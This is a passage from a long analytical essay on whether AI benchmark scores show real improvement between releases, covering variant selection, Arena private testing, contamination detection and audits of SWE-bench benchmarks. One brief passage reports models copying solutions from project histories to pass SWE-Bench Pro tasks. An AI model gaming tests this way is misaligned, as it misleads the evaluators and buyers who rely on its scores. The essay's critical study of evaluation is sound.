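In Epoch's example, the benchmarks ARC-AGI and WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML 0.08. For a model with an ability of 150, the exponent for ARC-AGI is −0.21 × 4.6, or about −0.97, which gives an expected score of 72%. The same model's expected score on WeirdML is 59%.

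The formula also works backwards. Suppose model A has taken only WeirdML and scored 59%, and model B has taken only ARC-AGI and scored 60%. Model B has the higher score, but solving for ability gives about 150 for A and 147 for B. (One test per model would be far too little in practice, as a single lucky or unlucky result would decide the answer.)

Epoch also has to estimate the difficulties and slopes, so it fits them together with the models' abilities, using all the scores it has collected. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because it is hard to judge a model's ability from a score near 0% or 100%. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

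Epoch AI gives each of the other models a 90% interval as well as an estimate. It puts Fable 5 at 162.5 (159.3 to 165.8) and Opus 5 at 161.6 (158.9 to 164.7). The best reasoning models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, they would gain fewer than three points in the ten weeks between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, less than half the width of Fable 5's interval. The ECI is good for following a year of progress, but I doubt it can reliably separate two neighbouring releases. Comparing two models directly may separate them somewhat better than their individual intervals suggest. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that Epoch changed its statistics partly to make such comparisons possible.

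Artificial Analysis launched its own index of this kind, the Progress Index, alongside version 5. It uses models run on both the old and new tests to link the two, so the scale can continue when the tests change. Anyone comparing Fable 5.1 in September with Fable 5.2 in November would want that continuity. However, *AI Trends*, where the company charts the results, gives neither a formula nor an interval, so small changes on the chart are hard to judge.

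A scale like this also needs a steady supply of hard tests. A blogger who writes as datamager replayed Artificial Analysis' past data across the version changes and proposed three rules: at least three tests should be harder than the best models can manage, no test should supply more than 40% of the measurement, and any test that models will probably outgrow within six months should be replaced. When datamager checked, only two tests were hard enough to count toward the first rule.

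The distances between models on such a scale are less reliable than their order. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a similar scale from 4,605 benchmark scores to estimate how fast AI prices fall once quality is taken into account. Removing the benchmarks suspected of contamination left the order of the models almost unchanged, with an agreement of 0.998, but it shifted the estimated price trend, a fall of 0.73 log points a year, by 0.49. For someone comparing releases, "5.2 is better than 5.1" is therefore a safer conclusion than "5.2 is a bigger step than 5.1 was".

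The essay *General capability* goes further and argues that capability has no proper unit. The ECI has risen roughly in a straight line, while METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a person, has risen much more steeply. If the time horizon were the true unit, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be bigger than all the progress before it. This seems right to me as a warning about graphs, but it does not affect a comparison in which one model beats another on nearly every test.

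### What a single number can hide

In any composite score, a gain in one place can offset a loss in another. On AA-Omniscience, Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of the questions correctly, up from 65.4% for Fable 5. But it was less likely to decline to answer when it didn't know. Of the questions it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 72.6%, up from 63.6%.

The test's own score adds a point for a correct answer, takes one away for a wrong one and ignores abstentions. Per 1,000 questions:

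| | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 654 | 672 |
| Wrong answers | 220 | 238 |
| Net score | 434 | 434 |

Fable 5.1 gave 18 more correct answers and 18 more wrong ones than Fable 5, so their scores on the test were the same. A reader who saw only the scores would conclude that the two models behave alike. But someone who checks every answer would probably prefer Fable 5.1, while someone who relies on the model not to answer when it is likely to be wrong would prefer Fable 5.

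The Intelligence Index combines the same answers in another way. In September it gave 8% of its weight to accuracy and 4% to avoiding wrong guesses. Fable 5.1's extra correct answers added 0.14 points to its index and its extra guessing subtracted 0.36, so the test lowered the index by about 0.2 points, while the index as a whole rose by four. These calculations are all correct, but they penalise wrong answers by different amounts, and standardising the tests cannot settle how large the penalty should be.

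The same pattern appears in office work. In September, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 scored almost the same on AA-Briefcase, at 1694 and 1685. Fable 5.1 scored higher on analytical quality (2025 to 1980) and lower on presentation (1495 to 1572).

The overall ranking can also lead a buyer to the wrong model. When version 5 came out, Opus 5.5 led the index with 58, but Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 46, led Terminal-Bench 4.0, and Gemini 4 Argon, at 50, led AutomationBench-AA. Evaluators can fairly answer that they publish the separate results next to the total, so buyers don't have to rely on the total alone. Datamager's replay was possible only because Artificial Analysis publishes those separate results.

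### Access, money and independence

An evaluator that uses the same rules for every model can still depend on the companies it tests. Anthropic, for example, let Artificial Analysis test Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 before release. Early access gives readers an outside score on release day, but it also gives developers some power over evaluators, since an evaluator that loses access will publish later than its rivals.

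There is no sign that early access softened the results for Fable 5.1. In its launch-day headline, Artificial Analysis ranked the model first but also noted that it cost 20% more per task than Fable 5, despite Anthropic's price cut. It reported the extra wrong guesses in the article. This is decent evidence that Artificial Analysis will publish unwelcome findings about a model it saw early, but we don't know what it would do with a finding that seriously threatened a launch.

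Early access also doesn't guarantee that an evaluator is testing only the new model. When Artificial Analysis ran Fable 5.1 with Anthropic's default fallback, older Claude models produced about 4% of the output tokens. For Fable 5, *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a fallback on roughly 8% of tasks.

The evaluators also have financial ties to the industry. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article about version 4 of the index published by Andrew Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, discloses that Ng has invested in Artificial Analysis. Many of the tests come from companies that do business in the field. Cognition, which created FrontierCode, sells a coding agent, and Surge AI sells training data to model developers. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) started an alliance for testing cyber defence with partners including IBM and NVIDIA, which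 also releases its own models. Artificial Analysis built its new index partly from tests that partners contributed. None of this shows that anyone manipulated a score, but "independent" here means independent of the developer whose model is being tested, not of the industry.

The best-known dispute is about Epoch AI's maths benchmark, FrontierMath. OpenAI paid for its development and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch did not make this public until December 2024, when OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored about 25% on the benchmark. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems didn't know about OpenAI's role. Critics pointed out that OpenAI could have trained on the problems or used them to choose between versions of its model.

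Epoch replied that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that it was keeping some of them back for its own checks. It also admitted that it should have been more open with the contributors. A verbal promise is weak protection, and nobody outside OpenAI could verify that it was kept. Epoch's later conduct is more reassuring. When it tested the released o3 itself, it published a score of about 10%, which embarrassed the company that had funded the benchmark. OpenAI had used an earlier version of the model and probably more computing power, so the gap between its score and Epoch's doesn't prove that it cheated. But an evaluator protecting its funder would have had reason to withhold the result. Epoch has since written a paper with Google DeepMind on combining benchmarks, so its ties to developers go beyond OpenAI.

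Some advocates of outside testing propose non-profit auditors funded by developers, governments and donors, so that an auditor could survive losing any one funder. Developers would have no seats on the auditors' boards. A developer would hand over its model at least a week before release and say which tests it wanted, and the auditor would commit in advance to publishing the results at launch. If the developer thought the standard harness understated its model, the auditor would also run the developer's harness and report both scores. That seems to me the best answer to the gpt-oss problem, because readers could see how much of a score depends on the harness.

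Euro NCAP, which has crash-tested cars since 1997, is the template for testing every AI model the same way. Carmakers can choose whether to take part. At first they attacked the programme, saying its standards were too severe for any car to earn the top rating, until Volvo earned it five months later. Euro NCAP has changed its tests many times since, but it marks ratings from different periods as not comparable.

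Cars stay on sale for years, though, while OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol after seven days. A week of testing before release would have taken as long as the model spent as the current version. Developers would have to slow down or let the auditor test an unfinished model, in which case someone would have to check that the finished one was the same.

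## The sceptics' case that published scores do not show improvement

Sceptics would have two complaints about a launch table even if an auditor confirmed every number in it and nobody had cheated. The developer chose which model to submit and which tests to show, so the table may contain its luckiest results. The tests may also have little to do with the work a buyer wants done, so even a real gain on them may be irrelevant to that buyer.

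### How picking the best variant raises a score

Towards the end of training, a developer usually has several variants of a model to choose from. Suppose that each variant has a true score of 50% on a benchmark, and that each measured score has a standard error of 2 points. A developer that tests ten variants and publishes the highest score will report 53.1% on average, compared with 50% if it tests only one.

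The expected best score is the true score plus the standard error times E(k), where E(k) is the average of the highest of k draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Variants tested (k) | E(k) | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 51.1% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 52.3% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 53.1% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 54.0% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 54.5% |

This distorts a comparison of two releases only if the developer chose from more variants of one than of the other. If it picked the old version from five variants and the new one from 27, the new version would seem 1.7 points better on average. The inflation would cancel out if it picked both from 27.

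The table assumes that each variant's luck is independent, which overstates the inflation for most benchmarks. Variants of one model tend to fail the same questions, so a set of questions that suits one will probably suit the others. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ).

*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) measured this correlation in five variants of Qwen2.5, a small open model. It was about 0.90 across the individual questions of two tests, but only 0.46 for the average of the two test scores, the kind of figure leaderboards rank by. Most of the noise in the average came from the smaller test, which had few questions. In the example above, the best of 27 variants would gain 1.3 points at a correlation of 0.90 and 2.9 points at 0.46.

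An outsider rarely knows either the correlation or the number of variants, so there is no standard correction. Yang and Chen instead ask how many hidden variants a developer could have tried before a published lead stopped being convincing. They examined 394 leads of one model over the next on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. Only three were large enough to be convincing even before allowing for selection. One of these, the lead of the third-placed model, would no longer be convincing if the developer had tried three or more variants.

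Picking the variant with the best score also gives customers a better model than a random pick would. If the variants' true scores vary as much as the noise does (2 points in each case), the top scorer of 27 will score about 5.7 points above the average variant, and half of that lead will be real. The launch table would overstate the model by the other half, 2.8 points.

An independent re-run removes only the inflation that came from a lucky run. The chosen variant keeps any advantage it had from the particular questions in the test, and removing that advantage requires new questions.

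### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of this kind of selection comes from Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena. Visitors write a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site uses the votes to rate each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million of these comparisons and 243 models. They found that Meta tested 27 private variants in the month before it released Llama 4, and that Google tested ten between January and March 2025. A developer could see how its private variants scored and publish only the score of the one it released.

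Singh and colleagues then tried this themselves, submitting two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model got 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

The operators disputed much of the study. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the error ranges of the identical copies overlap, so the 17-point gap is ordinary noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who picks the best of several scores can gain from noise alone.

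The two sides also disagree about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper reports about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena objects that these figures depend on a spread the researchers chose arbitrarily, and estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The experiment with identical copies allows a rough check. Its error ranges were a little over 20 points either way, which suggests a standard error of about 11 if they are 95% intervals. The best of 27 equal variants would then gain about 22 points. LMArena's figure implies a standard error of about 5, which is plausible for models with more votes. Both estimates are well below 100 points, but even an 11-point gain could move a model past a few rivals.

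LMArena's best argument is that the bias fades as a released model collects more votes, because the luck that raised its early rating doesn't carry over to new votes. If 3,000 early votes overstate a model's rating by 11 points and 2,000 new votes are unbiased, the combined rating is about 7 points too high, and the error keeps shrinking as more votes come in. Scores on a fixed benchmark aren't corrected in this way.

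The two sides also disagreed about whether private testing was fair. Singh and colleagues saw no academic lab testing privately and concluded that only some developers knew they could. LMArena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that anyone could submit variants, subject to its capacity. It added that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. The researchers disclose that several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

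The study made five recommendations. Arena's rules, set out in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, now meet one of them in full:

| Recommendation | Arena's rules in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every private score | Arena shares the scores of unreleased models only with their developer |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Developers may test several, within Arena's capacity |
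| Retire open and closed models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Show models with uncertain ratings more often | Public models typically have equal chances, with some adjustments |
| List all retired models | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena mostly chose to label the scores instead. Under its May 2025 rules, it marked a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. In September 2025 it extended the label to every model that had been tested anonymously, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

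The label matters most on launch day, because selection is likely to have inflated the ratings most when people compare models then. Gemini 4 Argon joined three of Arena's leaderboards on 30 September 2026, the day it was first released. Arena normally waits for at least 1,000 votes before listing a model, so many of Argon's votes probably came from anonymous testing.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta used the results of its private tests in April 2025. It advertised an Arena rating of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick, which put the model in second place, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. But the rating was for an "experimental chat version" that differed from the model Meta had released. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the released version came 32nd when Arena tested it.

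The experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and emoticons, which voters evidently liked. It fell from second place to fifth under an Arena setting meant to discount such features. Arena's operators said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to please human voters. Arena now requires developers that publish a score early to confirm in writing that the public model will be identical to the one tested.

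Meta denied training on test questions. But its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said in an interview after his departure was announced that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun has said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so he may have known this only second-hand.

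If he is right, the practice inflates scores more than picking one lucky variant would. Suppose five equally good variants take ten tests, and each score has a standard error of 2 points. Picking the variant with the best average raises that average by about 0.7 points. Picking the best variant separately for each test raises every score by about 2.3 points, and no model available to customers has all ten scores.

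Still, the episode doesn't show that all of Meta's numbers were wrong. Epoch's run of Maverick on GPQA Diamond came within 2.8 points of Meta's figure, a gap that chance could explain. The 32nd place probably makes the released model look worse than it was, since many models on Arena had nearly the same rating. On Epoch's combined index, Maverick ranked 15th of 101 models at its release, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*.

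### Which tests make the announcement

A developer can also choose which test results to publish. Suppose it runs 28 benchmarks on two equally good versions, again with a standard error of 2 points per score. Noise alone will make the new version look better on about half of them. If the developer publishes the 14 most favourable results, the table will show an average gain of about 2.3 points and hardly any losses.

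Anthropic's announcements show how the tests change from one release to the next. Coverage of Fable 5 in June highlighted SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming tasks on which the model scored 80.3%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In September, the table for Fable 5.1 opened with Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, on which the new version scored 52.6% and Fable 5 scored 24.7%, according to the software company Vellum. Fable 5's score on SWE-Bench Pro left its successor less room to improve, which is an innocent reason to give a newer test more prominence.

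AutomationBench is one of the more useful rows because it appears in the tables for both Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. Fable 5.1's score of 31.4% was published before anyone knew how Fable 5.2 would do, so Anthropic could not have picked the test for the 20-point gain that followed. The FrontierCode scores don't allow the same comparison, because Anthropic's November table used the new version 2.0. A developer may drop a test because models have nearly solved it or because its new model did badly, and outsiders can't tell which unless the developer explains.

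However, Fable 5.2 scored 16 points higher than Fable 5.1 on nine tests that Artificial Analysis had chosen before the model came out, so the improvement does not depend on Anthropic's choice of tests. Test selection is a much more plausible explanation for gains of two or three points.

In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded every benchmark mentioned in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 146 (63.2%) were each used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in just one release. The most popular, the maths competition AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, and the tenth most popular in 24.5%.

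These figures probably make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. The sample includes image, audio and video models, and nobody would expect an image model to share its tests with a coding model. It also excludes system cards, where developers often report more tests. Among closed models, only 23.7% of the benchmarks appeared in a single release. A test that only one developer uses can still be used to compare that developer's old and new versions, as long as the developer keeps using it.

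The study also found that developers increasingly write the tests themselves. Alone or with others, they had created 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models, and more than half of these dated from 2025. A reader who wants some protection from selective reporting could start with the tests that rival developers also chose. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) similarly keeps only the benchmarks that at least two of five developers cite in their release reports.

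### Whether the tests measure what buyers need

Some sceptics doubt the tests themselves, so even a complete set of scores would not satisfy them. A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A maths exam written in difficult English, for example, has low construct validity for pupils still learning the language, because it partly tests their English.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 articles on benchmarks from leading machine learning and language processing conferences, annotating each benchmark in depth to see what its designers had done to establish construct validity. They warn that when a benchmark's tasks are only weakly linked to the ability it is meant to measure, a high score can be irrelevant or misleading, and they offer designers a checklist for avoiding this. The review covers how researchers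 design tests, so a buyer can't use it to determine whether a particular score is wrong. It also draws on conference papers, while several of the tests in the autumn 2026 launch tables came from companies.

Baack and colleagues report that at least one of five popular tests of general knowledge and reasoning appeared in 74.5% of the announcements. One of the five is GPQA Diamond, whose questions are 47% chemistry, 43% physics and 10% biology. Another, Humanity's Last Exam, is 41% maths. A law firm would learn little from either test, even if the scores were accurate.

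Developers also describe the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench is a programming benchmark, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as one. Others filed it under reasoning or agent skills, and xAI once listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". A buyer who looks only at the headings could think that a model had improved at reasoning when it had improved at programming puzzles. (One researcher assigned the study's own categories, though the other two reviewed them.)

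Tests based on real use can have the same fault. Arena's leaderboard for agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) included a score meant to measure how well a model could be steered. The score counted only whether the model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. A model that got things right the first time earned no credit, and one that made more mistakes had more chances to pass. Arena changed the formula on 30 September 2026. Twelve days later it fixed a similar flaw in a score for command-line work, which had ignored sessions without errors. Some models moved a good deal on that leaderboard, although the models themselves had not changed.

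### What sceptics propose instead

The simplest proposal is for buyers to test models on their own work. *More than Marketing?* (2024), a study of how people use benchmarks to choose between models, argues that published scores may not give users enough information for a final choice. A buyer could take 100 finished jobs with known good results, run the old and new versions on them with the same settings, and count how often each succeeds. If each job cost $6.72, Fable 5.2's average per FrontierCode task, the test would cost about $670 per version. The buyer would also need time to judge the results, but could reuse the jobs for the next release.

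Where there is no single right answer, staff can compare the two versions' work without knowing which is which. In one set of votes, Arena found that people favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one used earlier in the conversation. It now corrects for both. A company can avoid the first bias by shuffling the order of the answers. The Maverick case suggests that style can sway judges, so they should probably check whether an answer is correct before saying which one they prefer.

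Sceptics also want developers to commit in advance to a list of tests, much as medical researchers register a trial before they know its result. The developer would name the benchmarks, their versions and the settings, then publish every score. Arena already does part of this for public models. Once testing starts, the developer can't stop it, and Arena publishes the score at the end. Developers can still withdraw unreleased models.

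A list of tests set in advance would soon be out of date, given that Artificial Analysis changed its index eight times in about five months. It would be more practical for developers to repeat the tests from their previous announcement, add any new ones they like, and give a reason for each old one they drop. This would take little extra work, since they already have the older model's scores.

Defenders of public benchmarks reply that nobody else can check a private test, the same objection that sceptics raise against developers. Private tests can also reintroduce selection, because buyers with striking results are more likely to talk about them and developers choose which customers to quote. Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5, for instance, includes favourable evaluations by customers such as Hebbia and IMC. Private tests therefore give the company that runs them good evidence, but they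 are rather weak evidence for everyone else.

The other reply is that scores on many different tests tend to rise together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives each model a single level of ability, as Epoch's index does, which would work badly if gains on one test were unrelated to gains on others. A developer can pick a variant that happens to do well on one leaderboard, but a variant is much less likely to do well by luck on 20 tests from different sources. Maverick, for example, reached second place on Arena but ranked well below that on a combined index. The Rosetta Stone paper left out models heavily optimised for a particular benchmark, so its data provide less evidence about the cases that worry sceptics most.

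If coding, law and maths benchmarks all rank models in the same order, they may be measuring one general ability rather than the three skills in their names. Psychologists check for this by asking whether tests of different abilities give suitably different results, and *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies the same idea to 56 benchmarks. A rise across all the benchmarks is good evidence that a new version is more capable overall, but it doesn't guarantee an improvement at any particular job.

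## Whether models have seen the tests, and whether the tests are sound

A newer model can also score higher on many tests at once because more of their tasks or answers were in its training data, which is called contamination. Like picking the best variant, contamination distorts a comparison only if the new version benefits more than the old one. Some tests are also flawed because they reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. SWE-bench, the bug-fixing benchmark, has had both problems, and each made the other harder to detect.

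### How test material gets into training data

Benchmark tasks can end up in a model's training data without anyone cheating. SWE-bench takes its tasks from 12 popular open-source Python projects, so the code, bug reports, fixes and discussions were on the web before the benchmark existed. Developers train on this kind of code because it is useful. Papers and blog posts also quote the tasks. Models also learn by imitating the outputs of other models. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined one collection of such outputs, NVIDIA's published records of AI agents attempting similar tasks. A developer that trains on these records or similar ones may be training on worked solutions without having downloaded the benchmark.

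Test questions sometimes end up word for word in a model's training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the public training data of Olmo 3 and found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles. The Olmo team had filtered its data to remove test questions and reported ZebraLogic among its results. It has since fixed the error, which outsiders could find only because the data was public.

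A later version's training data is more likely to contain a given test, because it usually ends later and can include benchmarks published after the older version was finished, along with later discussion of them. Larger models also gain more from the same leak. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models on data containing up to 3,162 copies of a maths test, and the larger ones benefited more from the same number of copies. But further training on fresh text reduced the effect, so a newer model hasn't necessarily memorised more.

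Current models seem to differ a lot in what they remember. *E2E-SWE* (2026) has models rebuild public software projects from a specification, then measures how much of the result matches the original code in stretches of 12 tokens. For Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5, more than half of the result matched on 24 to 30 tasks each, while eight other models didn't reach that level on any task. All the models had the same specifications, so those can't explain the difference.

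*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026, not the Singh of the Arena study) measured how much leaked test material raises a model's score. It used 2,048 new programming tasks whose answers depended on arbitrary facts that a model could not work out. Two copies of a model trained on different halves of the facts, so for every task one copy had seen the relevant fact and the other hadn't. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and the programming language, which is as large as many gains between releases. There is no standard correction to subtract from a real score, because the effect depends on the model, the test and how often the material was repeated.

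### Ways of looking for a leak

The oldest way to check whether a model has seen a test is to search its training data for the test's text. For GPT-3, OpenAI looked for matching runs of 13 words, and for GPT-4, matching stretches of 50 characters. Only someone with the training data can do this, and the search misses reworded copies. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for training items that posed the same problem in different words and found at least one for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition programming tasks, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. No published filter removed more than 6.5% of these reworded copies.

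The MBPP figure is less alarming than it sounds. One exercise, for example, asks for a function that flattens a nested list. Any programming course might cover this, and a model that learned it there has learned some programming. Spiesberger and colleagues also report that reworded copies of a reasoning test called MuSR raised scores by 10 to 11 points at a realistic rate of contamination, but they had to write those copies themselves because they had found none in Olmo's data.

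Benchmark creators can put a unique string of characters, often called a canary, in every file. Model developers can then exclude any document containing it from their training data, and outsiders can check whether a model can complete the string. This depends on developers filtering for the canary, and it fails once someone copies a question without it. It also doesn't protect SWE-bench, because the original code and fixes never contained one.

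Another approach uses the probabilities a language model assigns to each token of a text, which tend to be higher for text it trained on. The signal from one question is too noisy, so auditors combine many questions and test whether the model assigns higher probabilities to the benchmark than to a similar set it didn't train on. Finding such a set is the hard part, because differences in style or topic can also change the probabilities and be mistaken for a leak.

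*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three methods of this kind on 25 models and found that they were right in 201 of 335 cases. With a well-matched comparison set, the best method was right in 28 of 32 cases. Another method, which checks whether seeing other questions from the same benchmark makes the model more confident, flagged all 32 sets as contaminated, though half were clean. These methods also need token probabilities, which outsiders often can't get for closed models. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites evidence that small changes of wording can alter the verdict.

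Changing the wording or numbers in the questions is a way to check for memorisation without access to the model's insides. If a model had memorised the answers, its score should fall. When Schaeffer and colleagues tested small models this way, the whole gain from the leak vanished. In Singh's LeakScale most of it remained, with an average gain of 6.3 points on the original tasks, 6.3 on paraphrases and 4.1 on tasks with a changed structure. This is probably because Schaeffer's models had memorised solutions as text, while Singh's had learned a fact that helps however the question is worded. So a drop after rewriting suggests memorisation, but a model whose score holds steady may still have benefited from a leak.

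Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, applied this idea to SWE-bench Verified. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files, functions and classes (QuerySet became LedgerSuite, for example), reordered the code and rewrote the part near the bug, without changing what the software did. Four models' scores fell by between 6.0 and 14.4 points. To check that the changes hadn't just made the tasks harder, the researchers made the same kinds of changes to tasks newer than the models, and scores on those stayed about the same. Part of the loss may still reflect familiarity with famous projects such as Django, a toolkit for building websites, rather than knowledge of the test. A customer who uses Django would want the model to have that familiarity.

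Tasks dated after a model's training cut-off can't have been in its training data. A much lower score on them than on older tasks suggests that the older tasks leaked into that data, though the new tasks may be harder, as with OpenAI's two sets of software vulnerabilities. Tasks from June won't be in the training data of a model with a May cut-off, but they may be in its successor's, so comparing the two versions requires tasks dated after both cut-offs.

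Finally, a tester can ask the model to recall the answer while revealing as little of the question as possible. Reciting a fix word for word is strong evidence of exposure, but failing to do so is only weak evidence against it, since a model may have learned something useful without being able to recite it. Chen and colleagues had human experts reveal SWE-bench Verified tasks piece by piece to models that could not see the code. For every model, more than 65% of the tasks showed signs of a leak. The weakest evidence counted was naming an affected file or function, which a model might do just by knowing the project well. Each model could also recall parts of the actual fix or its tests for more than 18% of the tasks, which is stronger evidence of a leak.

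### The first audit: SWE-bench Verified

In the original SWE-bench, released in 2023, a model gets a project's code and a bug report and must change the code to fix the bug. Hidden tests then check its changes. Some of these tests fail before the bug is fixed and must pass afterwards, and others check that nothing else has broken. The programmers who originally fixed the bug wrote most of the tests, and they wrote them to check their own fix, not every fix that would work.

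Many tasks in the original SWE-bench were unfair. In 2024 OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 of them, with three developers per task, and dropped 68.3%. It selected 500 of the rest to form SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the original, and its score also rose when tasks of similar difficulty were compared. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) already warned that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks.

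By early 2026 progress had slowed. The best score had gone from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining tasks were too hard or simply broken. It took the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked any problem they flagged. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on 23 February, reports that 59.4% had material flaws:

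| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require details of the original fix | 35.5% | A test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name the bug report never mentions |
| Tests check for things the task doesn't ask for | 18.8% | The original change fixed three bugs, but the task describes one |
| Other | 5.1% | |

OpenAI chose tasks that o3 had struggled with, so the 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. It comes to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the 500, which is a minimum because the audit did not cover the other 362.

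The Django task numbered 14725 shows how a flawed test can reward a model for what it saw in training. The hidden tests require a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. A good programmer could easily add the feature under another name and fail. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and its reasoning included a reference to an `edit_only` parameter "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". Django had introduced it in version 4.1. The model was drawing on Django's release notes, so it could have known the name without having seen SWE-bench. This knowledge would have mattered much less if the tests had accepted any sensible parameter name.

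GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On a 500-task benchmark that is worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the whole industry's gain over the previous six months. (Older models may have solved some of the same tasks, so this doesn't mean the gain was fake.)

OpenAI also tested recall by giving GPT-5 up to 15 turns per task to draw out details from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 was given the answers, so another model checked that it hadn't revealed them in the strongest cases. All three models could reproduce some fixes or task descriptions. Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recalled details from just a task's identification number. OpenAI published examples rather than counts, so the audit can't show which model gained most. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

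### The second audit: SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, has 731 public tasks. Each comes with a written list of requirements, which was meant to make up for unclear bug reports. OpenAI found some contamination there too, but less, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

The next day, the blog post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* described an audit of 100 random tasks, done with help from Claude. The most common fault was a test that barely checked the requested feature. One test required a wrong answer. It covered an "is not one of" operator, which should return true for the number 3 and a list without a 3. The project's programmers had got this wrong at the time, so the test expected false, and a model that implemented the operator correctly would fail.

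The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The 80.3% matches the score reported for Fable 5 in June. In July 2026 OpenAI published another audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark, about five months after making it. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of these broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarizes the two results as "about 30%". The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one case in which the task description called for a single space and the hidden test required two.

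OpenAI had a reason to want SWE-Bench Pro dropped. When Artificial Analysis ran GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's coding tool, the model scored only 31 on that benchmark and 64 to 84 on other tests. Artificial Analysis had already replaced SWE-Bench Pro in its coding index in mid-June, because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. The Decoder reports that the switch raised GPT-5.5's index score from 65 to 76, moving it past Opus 4.8, which scored 73.

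But other audits broadly support OpenAI. For *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had two AI models look for tests that reject correct fixes. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) used an AI audit to rate the quality of each task's tests. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), mostly from Scale AI itself, went through the whole benchmark to repair it.

| Audit of SWE-Bench Pro | What it counted | Tasks, out of 731 |
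|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, agents and a researcher | Broken | 200 (27%) |
| OpenAI, engineers | Broken | 249 (34%) |
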